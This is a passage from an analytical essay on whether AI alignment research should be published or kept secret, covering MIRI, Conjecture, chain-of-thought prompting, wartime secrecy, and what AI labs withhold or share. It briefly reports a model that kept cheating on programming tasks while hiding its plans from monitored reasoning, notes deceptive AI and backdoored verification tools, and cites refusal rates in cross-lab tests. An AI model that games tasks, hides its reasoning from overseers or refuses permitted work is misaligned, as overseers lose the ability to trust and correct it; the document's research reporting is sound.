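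Bushnaq had objected that capabilities research would speed up just as much as safety research. Demski replied with an analogy. A reckless teenager who is always running near cliffs is offered magic shoes that make him faster but also sharpen his reactions and judgement. Demski would give him the shoes, since without them he will probably run off a cliff sooner or later. The analogy assumes that the shoes improve the teenager's judgement enough to make up for the added speed, which Demski's critics dispute.

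Demski limits his claim to a world in which slop is the main danger. If AI systems deliberately deceive their developers, better reasoning could make them better at deception, and he accepts that publication would then do harm. Another commenter wanted researchers to develop such methods privately, show them to a few trusted people, and take them to the leading companies only near the end. Demski thought outsiders would have less influence on those companies every year, so anyone who planned to share an idea eventually should start early.

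### Which research is likely to spill over most

Few cases are documented, so any ranking of alignment research by its effect on capabilities is partly guesswork. Work of the kind Demski proposes probably ranks highest. More reliable reasoning is itself a capability, and developers could use it in nearly everything their systems do, including research on better AI. A large success would also be hard to replace, since companies are already trying to solve the problem and haven't.

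Better ways of training models on human judgements, such as RLHF and process supervision, went straight into commercial systems or experiments with them, and companies need no further insight to apply them. But companies that want such methods also look for them themselves, so publication often brings their use forward by less than their importance suggests.

Interpretability research, which studies how networks compute, usually advances capabilities much less, although in the worst case it may advance them more. Years of this work have produced a useful test for new architectures and a few small savings, but an explanation of why one design learns faster than another could have a far larger effect. Tools that only detect or adjust a particular behaviour are less risky because they mostly improve models that have already been trained.

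Theories of agency and reasoning seldom reach capabilities researchers. They rank low because turning one into a working system takes years of further work by people who would first have to be convinced it was worthwhile. They don't rank last because a theory such as logical induction might still change how AI reasons, though even its admirers can't say whether it will.

Alignment research probably advances capabilities least directly when it restricts what a model will do, such as by making it resist jailbreaks or removing what it knows about pathogens. A competitor learns little from this work about building a stronger model. The work may still help sell a model, since a hospital or a bank is more likely to buy a system that strangers can't easily turn against it.

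## Whether secrecy holds and what it costs

Alignment organisations, physicists and governments have all tried to keep ideas secret, and each attempt provides some evidence of how long secrecy held or what its drawbacks were.

### MIRI's closed research

When MIRI stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, it predicted that the policy would speed up its research. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed." The project had looked for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

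Soares suggested that the work might have failed because the team carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed, but he didn't know which. He didn't mention secrecy, but it could have made bad execution or a flawed theory worse, since outside critics sometimes notice these problems before the people involved do. He also said the work had moved too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

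Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy made the project fail. Nobody tried the same project in the open, and the details are still private, so they can't judge whether a critic would have saved the team any time. MIRI published other work in the same year, including new mathematical models of agents, but it warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Comparing MIRI with the rest of the field doesn't help either, because its leaders were just as pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, many of which other researchers had developed in public. If the problem is as hard as MIRI believes, both open and closed research would have failed by 2020.

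MIRI's experience during the pandemic also cast some doubt on its best evidence for secrecy, which was that its researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. In 2020 many of them moved to the countryside and lived and worked together in small groups. They found the benefits surprisingly large, saying that research felt faster and that they changed course more readily. MIRI had noticed before that small retreats produce unusually good conversations, and it now wanted its everyday workplace to feel like one. Its research was already private by default before the move, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the quiet or the company. Some of the improvement at the earlier retreats may also have come from something other than secrecy.

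In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and hoped instead for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It said that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. This plan depends on persuading governments and the public, which requires MIRI to explain its views. In 2021, someone had defended MIRI against the charge of being an advocacy group by pointing out that it had said almost nothing for four years.

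Outsiders had predicted some of the policy's drawbacks in the forum discussion that Bensinger (2018) opened with *On MIRI's new research directions*. One commenter, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, expected to be frustrated if it duplicated work MIRI had already done. Another worried that people who might join MIRI in five years could no longer prepare by reading its recent work and thinking about the right questions for years before they arrived. A third thought the policy was bad for building a field but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own research progress. Nobody can say how much duplication followed, because a student who repeats a secret result doesn't find out that it was already known.

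Deciding what to release takes time as well. According to a commenter, MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, the theory that Demski now hopes will make AI reason more reliably. The commenter also said Soares had used the closed approach to solve the original version of the problem of how an agent can trust the successors it builds. Soares hadn't published the solution, so the commenter was taking his word for it.

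### What secrecy was like from the inside

Secrecy at MIRI limited discussion even among its own researchers, according to Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), although a closed group is supposed to let its members talk freely with each other. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that teaches reasoning skills.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. By the end of that time, before MIRI announced its policy publicly, many colleagues were working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because somebody with a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. They were supposed to tell an executive about their work instead, and he would put people with similar projects in touch.

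That arrangement gives up much of what MIRI wanted from a closed group. Two researchers with related ideas would meet only if the executive understood both projects well enough to see the connection.

Taylor also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, arguing that open discussion would bring it sooner. In a second essay that year, *Occupational Infohazards*, she says MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the harm publishing might do, but not about its benefits or the harm of concealment. She thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of progressing at a decent pace, and so would lose the race it was worried about. A friend who visited came away thinking that MIRI cared more about not being responsible for a dangerous AI than about whether somebody built a safe one.

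Her most serious criticism is that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. Employees and donors could see neither the research, which was supposedly dangerous, nor the evidence that it was dangerous. She recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already public and encouraging her to work out for herself how they fit together. She took this to mean that he knew of a workable design. *Occupational Infohazards* includes his correction that he had not meant to call this likely and had not expected either of them to find such a design. If his correction is accurate, secrecy made MIRI seem to know more than it did, even to an employee.

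Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and believes MIRI's secrecy contributed to it, along with many other things. She thought she might do enormous harm and could not talk about it, which she found very stressful. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that most such crises around MIRI had more to do with a social circle outside the organisation. Taylor disputed this. Soares thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but said she had misunderstood some of their conversations and that such misunderstandings had been common between them.

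One person's memories can't show how most of the staff felt. Taylor also left before MIRI announced the policy, which may have worked better afterwards. But her account shows that a group can be closed to outsiders without being open internally, and the arguments for closed research mostly assume internal openness.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) shows how much administration careful secrecy requires. Conjecture, a London alignment company, sorts its projects into secret, private and public, as Apollo Research does, and keeps a written list of everyone who knows about each secret project. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret.

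Conjecture's policy covers more than inventions. Staff may not reveal that the company has used a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the technique. They may say that they work on secret projects, but ideally only people who need to know should learn how many there are or who works on them. By default, staff discuss secret and private projects aloud and avoid writing anything down. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, knows every secret, and the company dismisses anyone who deliberately leaks one.

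Opening a project up is slow because everyone on it, as well as Leahy, must agree before it can go from secret to private. To make it public, they must all agree again and persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, since the most cautious member decides for everyone. That is useful when an idea would do harm, but it also means one nervous colleague can keep a helpful alignment idea private.

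Conjecture admitted that secrecy can hurt productivity, and said it was publishing its secrecy rules partly so that others could hold it accountable. But the rules will last only as long as Conjecture's leaders want to keep them. Critics pointed out that Leahy had earlier helped found an organisation that did all its research in public, and might change his mind again.

### The trick that gamers found

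Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out its steps before it answers, which often improves the answer. It is an unusual example of a capability idea that somebody reportedly tried to keep secret. According to a commenter on an alignment forum, Conjecture kept the idea to itself for a month or two, and several other people thought of it independently in that time. The commenter added that any schoolteacher would have known it was a good idea.

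The story is second-hand, and the dates make this version doubtful. Google researchers published the best-known paper on the technique in January 2022, and Conjecture announced itself publicly that April. If the story is true, Conjecture's founders probably had the idea before the company existed. There were also no formal rules to follow then, since the July policy describes all earlier discussions of the subject as informal.

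In any case, the idea was already public. According to Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did*, anonymous players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, found in July 2020 that the model did better at mathematics when a character in the game talked through the problem. The players shared the technique on Twitter, Reddit and LessWrong over the next year and a half. The blog is not a strong source, but a participant in a separate forum discussion also said the technique had been spreading long before the paper.

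Chain-of-thought reasoning is an awkward example for both sides. Nobody could have kept the idea secret, since people playing a game came across it within weeks of getting access to GPT-3. But it was public for about 18 months before most researchers took it seriously. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that Google's paper on the technique came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so a model already in use turned out to be much more capable than people had realised. The Google researchers mainly added careful tests showing that the technique worked, and on which problems. Keeping those tests private might have delayed its use more than keeping quiet about the idea.

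People also disagreed about how much that delay would have mattered. One participant in the forum discussion said many groups began training their models on such reasoning as soon as the technique became public. Another couldn't see a large gain, because neither ChatGPT nor the leading programming models of the time depended on it. Developers have since built reasoning models, which owe a good deal to the idea. So even people who had the idea in 2020 and worried about its consequences would have had trouble judging how dangerous it was.

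### Physicists and fission

The best-known attempt by scientists to keep their own results secret began in early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission. Like Rotblat, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that fission might allow a chain reaction. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish measurements of the neutrons released by fission, because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

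The attempt failed within weeks. In March, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases neutrons. When Szilard's friends urged the group to hold back further results, it replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which was too high but left little doubt that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about the military uses of uranium. The Americans then published their own papers because they no longer had a reason to wait.

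A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. To sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, physicists had to slow the neutrons down without absorbing too many. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that very pure graphite could do this. Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish the measurement, and the university's George Pegram eventually took Szilard's side. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce, and never achieved a sustained chain reaction. Fermi's team used graphite to achieve one in Chicago in December 1942.

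If Bothe had read the Columbia result, he might well have looked for the impurities. That makes this the strongest historical example of a withheld result that mattered, though historians disagree about how much. The historian Mark Walker argues that German officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water partly because of the cost. The German army also decided in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would not come soon enough to affect the war, and never committed the resources that America did. With good graphite, Germany might have built a reactor sooner, but it would still have been a long way from a bomb.

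The two attempts differed in ways that matter for AI. In 1939 Szilard was trying to hide something that any good laboratory could measure and several already were measuring, and he had no authority over the people he needed to persuade. In 1940 he only had to keep one number within one university, in a country whose physicists were beginning to accept censorship. Physicists everywhere knew graphite was a candidate, but Columbia's measurement showed that it worked. This fits leogao's view that the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct.

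Bothe's mistake also did more to hide the answer than American silence could have done alone, because an expert's false negative gives people a reason to stop looking, which silence does not. Similarly, some doctors suspected by the 1940s that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, but a respected pathologist looked for the bacteria with the wrong stain and found nothing, which helped to keep the hypothesis out of favor for decades.

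A sudden lack of publications can even show outsiders where to look. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on fission, until recently one of the most exciting subjects in physics. He wrote to Stalin that the two countries must be working on a bomb. It isn't clear that Stalin read the letter, and Soviet spies had already reported on the British project. Either way, the secrecy did not keep the work from a government determined to learn about it.

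### Patents and journals in wartime

In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross measured how secrecy affects research. He studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors who received an order could not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad, and the patent office stopped examining their application. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could compare how later inventors used these inventions with how they used similar ones that had stayed public.

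He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but in doing so they also reduced and delayed the inventions that built on it and made it harder for inventors to turn their work into products. Having fewer inventions build on an idea is the whole purpose of secrecy for capability ideas, but it is mostly a loss for alignment ideas, except where the missing inventions would have advanced capabilities.

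Gross's evidence may apply only partly to AI. A government with wartime powers enforced the secrecy orders, while an alignment researcher has to rely on others' promises of secrecy. Most of the inventions were devices and materials, which are harder to pass on from memory than an idea about how to train a network. Officials also picked the inventions that looked most important, so even a careful comparison may miss ways those inventions differed from the rest.

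Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied a larger interruption in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). The First World War split science into two camps, and Allied scientists kept boycotting those from Germany and its partners for years afterwards. Journals from the other side arrived late or not at all. The study compared how output changed after 1914 for scientists who had depended heavily on leading research from abroad and for those in fields where their own country had produced most of it.

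Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in the best journals, produced less Nobel-nominated work, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was about twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. This suggests that access to the very best work matters most.

If alignment resembles the sciences in that study, the field could lose much of the benefit of openness by withholding only its few most important results. But the same should hold for capabilities, so withholding a few outstanding capability ideas might slow rivals disproportionately. The war also ended visits, conferences and friendships between the camps, which withholding one alignment paper does not do.

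Greenblatt's calculation depends on how much secrecy would slow alignment research as a whole. Neither study gives that figure, but they make it hard to believe that it is zero.

### How quickly rivals catch up

More recent evidence comes from AI companies, which already keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Competitors released similar models within months.

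| Release | Date | Time since the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba's QwQ preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| DeepSeek R1, with a paper and a downloadable model | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |

These times are counted from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI had the idea earlier. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, and later linked that work to o1. Counting from November 2023, competitors needed about a year. OpenAI's secret seems to have held better before the product came out than afterwards, as Bostrom's notion of an idea hazard would suggest. Everyone learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and that its answers improved when it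 reasoned for longer. Competitors could then work on reproducing the approach without first having to find out whether it would work.

The release also gave competitors something to copy. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a shortcut known as distillation. Hiding the raw reasoning makes this harder. AI companies still hide it, and *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how they send it to software developers only in encrypted form.

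Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anybody can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gap may differ from the rediscovery lag, but if the lag were also four months, the capability idea discussed earlier would bring dangerous AI forward by six days, instead of the 18 days calculated with a one-year lag.

But the lag between models depends on more than how quickly ideas spread. A developer that knows exactly what to do still needs enough chips, and many developers of open models have fewer than the leading American companies. It also has to collect data and train the model, which alone can take months, so the lag for ideas could be much shorter than four months. It could also be longer, because distillation lets a follower copy what a model can do without finding out how its developer achieved it. Open models may also do better on well-known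 tests than in everyday use, and companies may use their best models internally for some time before releasing them.

The lag also reflects how much researchers still publish. DeepSeek described R1's training in detail, and other developers learned from it. If every company had kept such work to itself, followers would have had to rediscover more, and the lag would probably have been longer. So a short lag doesn't show that general secrecy would achieve little, though it does suggest that a single company can't count on staying ahead for long once others can see from a product that something is possible.

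One commenter argued that independent discoveries in AI usually come a few months apart, so someone who has kept a capability idea private for more than six months and can't find it in print should suspect that it doesn't work. This is good advice for people inclined to overrate their ideas. But it is less reliable now that companies publish less, since an idea may be missing from the literature because several companies are using it and keeping it secret. Even the correction to OpenAI's advice about model size took two years to appear in print.

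### Who reads alignment research

Alignment researchers who publish may still get some of the benefits of secrecy, because hardly anybody reads their work. One alignment theorist calls this the "Nobody Cares" model. The typical paper gets almost no citations, and many people who cite a paper haven't read it properly. Engineers mostly ignore an idea until they see an impressive demonstration of it, as Chan and leogao also argue. The theorist concluded that people working on alignment theory mostly needn't worry about privacy, as long as they don't produce such demonstrations, aren't well known outside the field, and aren't working on something that would advance capabilities directly and substantially.

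The theorist pointed out that relying on being ignored works only while a researcher remains obscure. If the researcher becomes famous in five years, readers will go back to the earlier posts, which will still be online.

A colleague objected that the readers to worry about were the few pioneers who look for the next big idea long before it becomes fashionable, not the average engineer. He compared most of the industry to people competing to build the fastest train, while somebody else tries to build the first rocket but lacks heat-resistant tiles. That person won't follow the news about trains, but will read every obscure paper on tiles. The argument persuaded the theorist, at least about this case. Few people write about his subject, so anyone looking for work on it would probably find his, and a pioneer wouldn't need a demonstration to see its value.

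The history of induction heads gives some support to the colleague's view. H3's designers were looking for what their models lacked, and they soon used Anthropic's explanation of these heads. But Anthropic was already well known, so this doesn't show that the designers would have found the same idea in an unknown author's post.

Obscurity may also protect less than it seems to, because a single reader could do harm. Suppose five pioneers could each turn an idea into a large advance in capabilities, and each has a 10% chance of finding an obscure post about it. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If 100 alignment researchers could build on the idea and each has the same 10% chance, about ten will read it. Obscurity then removes 90% of the useful readers but only about 59% of the risk. It works better if alignment researchers follow the forum where it's posted and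 pioneers don't, which is probably the case today.

Another researcher thought it was self-defeating to rely on being ignored, because her work could help with alignment only if whoever builds AGI had heard of it and other people extended it. She accepted that her theories might advance capabilities, but she thought AI built on theoretical insight, even if it came sooner, was more likely to go well than AI built by trial and error.

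The theorist answered that work can reach people who know what to look for without being popular. Somebody who thinks hard about alignment will run into the same questions he did and search for answers, while an engineer who only wants a more capable model is less likely to ask them. This reply is fair for other alignment researchers but weaker for the developers who would eventually have to use the method, since many of them are the engineers he expects to ignore it.

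Obscure work can also spread through the people who build on it. A commenter expected the alignment field to grow a great deal, and thought a little-known idea might pass through several other researchers before one of them produced a widely noticed demonstration. By then the original author could not stop the idea from spreading. The commenter had once considered strict secrecy but decided against it, because working privately makes collaboration much harder and researchers who can't show their work have trouble finding money to live on.

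Widespread caution also makes it harder to discuss which ideas are dangerous. Another forum author suspected that debates about AI strategy were so vague because they depended on detailed views of how AGI might work, and the people with the best views were the least willing to share them. The colleague who worried about pioneers thought the ideal was to work out the entire path to AGI, tell nobody, and then publish only ideas that weren't on it. He admitted that the first step was hard, and researchers who haven't completed it can't use his rule to decide what to publish.

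## What AI companies publish and withhold

Most leading AI companies publish a good deal of alignment research but keep their best methods for building more capable models secret. People who favor publishing alignment ideas and withholding capability ideas would want roughly this. But a company that cared only about profit would do much the same, since alignment papers attract recruits and goodwill, while capability papers help competitors. Whether a company publishes methods that make a model both safer and easier to sell is better evidence of its aims.

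### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish research that makes AI better at all kinds of tasks, such as making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities. It divides the company's safety research into "alignment capabilities," meaning new ways to train AI to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science," meaning ways to find out whether that training worked.

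Anthropic accepts that alignment capabilities research, which includes RLHF, often has economic value. It argues that later safety methods build on this work, and that more honest models can help with alignment research. It also hopes that developers will invest more in safety once they see that alignment makes a model more valuable. Nielsen, by contrast, worries that making AI easier to sell brings superintelligence closer.

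Anthropic has published at least one method that competitors could use. In December 2022, before it released Claude to the public, it described Constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI system then judges which answers follow the principles best. This replaces many expensive human judgements, so a company concerned only with profit would have had some reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has since released tools for tracing the computations inside a network and, in January 2026, a long document on how it wants Claude to behave, which anybody may reuse. It hasn't published the full details of how it trains Claude on that document.

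The rule against publishing capability work isn't strict. In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers explained how they built a research system in which one copy of Claude directs several others, and reported that the system beat a single copy by about 90% on an internal test. Their explanation helps other people build more capable products, but not train a stronger model.

Anthropic also said in 2023 that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, even when it didn't publish how they worked. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, claims that the company's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, then released models that did so without clearly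 acknowledging a change. If that is right, Anthropic has relaxed the limits on releases that cost it sales but still withholds its methods, which also protects its business. The o1 preview showed how much competitors can learn from a product even when its developer hasn't explained how it works.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls on academics, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do more interpretability research. He also says openly that Anthropic will try to use it commercially, to gain a unique advantage where customers need explanations. Mortgage lenders, for instance, sometimes can't use AI because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Amodei tells competitors who don't want Anthropic to have this advantage to invest in interpretability too, and he hopes the prospect of profit will bring more people into the field. Soares, by contrast,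 wanted members of his proposed research network to promise not to use what they learned for capabilities.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 charter set different expectations for sharing safety research and other research. The company was still publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future and to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. It also promised to promote the wide adoption of safety research by other developers. Later that year, Jack Clark told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on its expectation that it would publish less.

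OpenAI did publish less, and safety was only part of the reason. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change. Companies seldom say which motive matters more.

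OpenAI still describes some of its alignment methods in detail. In December 2024 it published one called deliberative alignment. Its researchers show a model the relevant safety rules and have it use them to reason through requests. They use a second model to select the examples that follow the rules well. Then they train the first model on those examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them on its own, and finish with reinforcement learning. Another company could try this, but it would need a model that already reasons well.

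Some of OpenAI's findings are useful mainly as advice to competitors. In March 2025 its researchers reported that when they penalised a model for planning, in its written reasoning, to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. In July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations jointly asked developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. If OpenAI had kept the March finding secret, its own models might have stayed readable while other developers unknowingly trained theirs to hide their plans.

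When OpenAI released the o1 preview, it said it had decided not to show users the model's raw reasoning after considering user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor that reasoning. It wanted the model to reason without being trained to make its thoughts presentable, and didn't want to show users the unpolished result. Outside researchers therefore can't read much of the evidence they would need to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't.

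*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the more recent statement by OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't mention publishing research. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious alignment problems before it goes any further. He also calls the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 "a misplaced worry." That worry was mostly about misuse, but OpenAI may be slower to withhold things next time if it sees its earlier caution as a mistake.

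### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that they couldn't imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research.

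The restrictions seem to have affected some safety papers. An employee told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had blocked another on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work of both kinds. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw.

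If the employee was right, the reasons were embarrassment and diplomacy, not spillover. DeepMind kept publishing its research on alignment methods. In the same week as the newspaper's report, it published a paper of about 145 pages on its approach to making AGI safe. A week earlier, its interpretability team had announced that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating the concepts inside a network, did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests. The team said it would give them lower priority. Reporting a disappointing result like this can save other researchers months of work.

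When a six-month embargo does apply to an alignment idea, it delays alignment research. In the model used earlier, if the idea speeds up that research by 20%, the delay is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The same embargo on an idea that speeds up capabilities by 5% delays dangerous AI by about nine days, provided nobody else finds the idea in the meantime.

Nolan also reports figures from the data company Zeki that bear on Bostrom's prediction about recruitment. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the company less attractive. But a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish capability work either. Better pay,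 shares in companies that had yet to go public, and frustration with Google's focus on products probably explain more of the departures than the publication rules do.

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's present company, is a clearer example of closed research. Its founders said in 2024 that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead. The company has published very little, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping that promise. If it finds an alignment method and tells nobody, the method will help only if Safe Superintelligence builds the most powerful system. Sutskever has moved somewhat towards openness about AI systems, if not about methods. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like, and expected competing companies to collaborate more on safety as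 AI became more powerful.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Outsiders can usually see that a result is missing, but not why. A company could have any of several motives for withholding it, and the motive affects what the company has reason to hide and for how long.

| Motive | What a company has reason to withhold | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Methods that competitors could copy, and results that make its products look bad | When competitors have the method or customers no longer care |
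| Security | Ways to attack a model or to get dangerous help from it | When developers have fixed the flaw, if they can |
| Legal exposure | Details of training data, and criticism by staff | When the lawsuit ends or the contract changes |
| Concern about timelines | Anything that would speed up capabilities, even if the company won't use it | When others have found it, or when alignment is far enough along |

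A company worried about speeding up AI development would keep a powerful training method secret even after deciding not to use it, when secrecy no longer had commercial value. Outsiders are very unlikely to see this happen. They can see a fixed embargo like DeepMind's six-month one, which fits a commercial motive better than that worry, since a method doesn't become less dangerous just because six months have passed.

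Legal reasons for withholding information can be hard to distinguish from other reasons. A company that describes its training data may be giving copyright owners evidence to use against it. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, so other developers know how much such evidence could cost them.

Contracts can also silence individual researchers. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, summarises *Washington Post* reporting that many of DeepMind's London staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to get their jobs. Some say it keeps them from telling the public about possible harms from AI. It isn't clear whether Google would, or legally could, enforce the agreement, but one employee thought it was meant to intimidate people regardless. OpenAI dropped a similar restriction on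 departing staff in 2024 after the press reported that they could lose equity they had already earned.

These agreements mostly suppress bad news and don't protect any method. The observer in the earlier example, who hears no arguments of either kind, will be too calm if bad news is being filtered out. The DeepMind employees want to speak, but an observer can't tell their silence from the voluntary silence Leake approves of.

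Clear public cases of a company withholding an alignment method because it could also advance capabilities are hard to find. Of the examples here, OpenAI's hidden reasoning comes closest because the company gave its reasons, but it withheld a model's outputs rather than a method, and one of those reasons was competition. Small organisations such as MIRI and Conjecture have stated the concern about capabilities most clearly. Large companies may rarely think an alignment idea is too dangerous to publish, or they may not announce it when they do, because, as Bostrom warned, people who notice concealment learn that there is something worth finding.

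### Sharing between companies

Companies can also share safety information with each other without publishing it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one company discovers a new way to get past a model's safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers read about it. The agreement does little for somebody with a new alignment method, because it covers dangers rather than ways to train models.

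OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of whether models make up answers. OpenAI's models declined far less often and made more mistakes.

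Neither company had to reveal its training methods, and each got the kind of informed outside opinion on safety that Bostrom recommends. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. So the two companies could keep safety testing separate from their rivalry, at least for models already on sale.

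Amodei suggests that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, partly so that companies can learn from each other. He thinks it is too early to require specific interpretability tests.

### What rival states could share

Sharing is harder with a rival government, but in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

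*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for areas of AI safety where something similar might be possible. It considers whether cooperation would advance capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. The first risk is spillover, but a government might worry more about helping a rival, even if overall progress hardly changed.

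| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

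Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. This seldom improves the system, but a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols include standards for reporting accidents and for deciding when a model is too risky. They carry little risk because they mostly contain common knowledge, which also limits how much anyone can learn from them.

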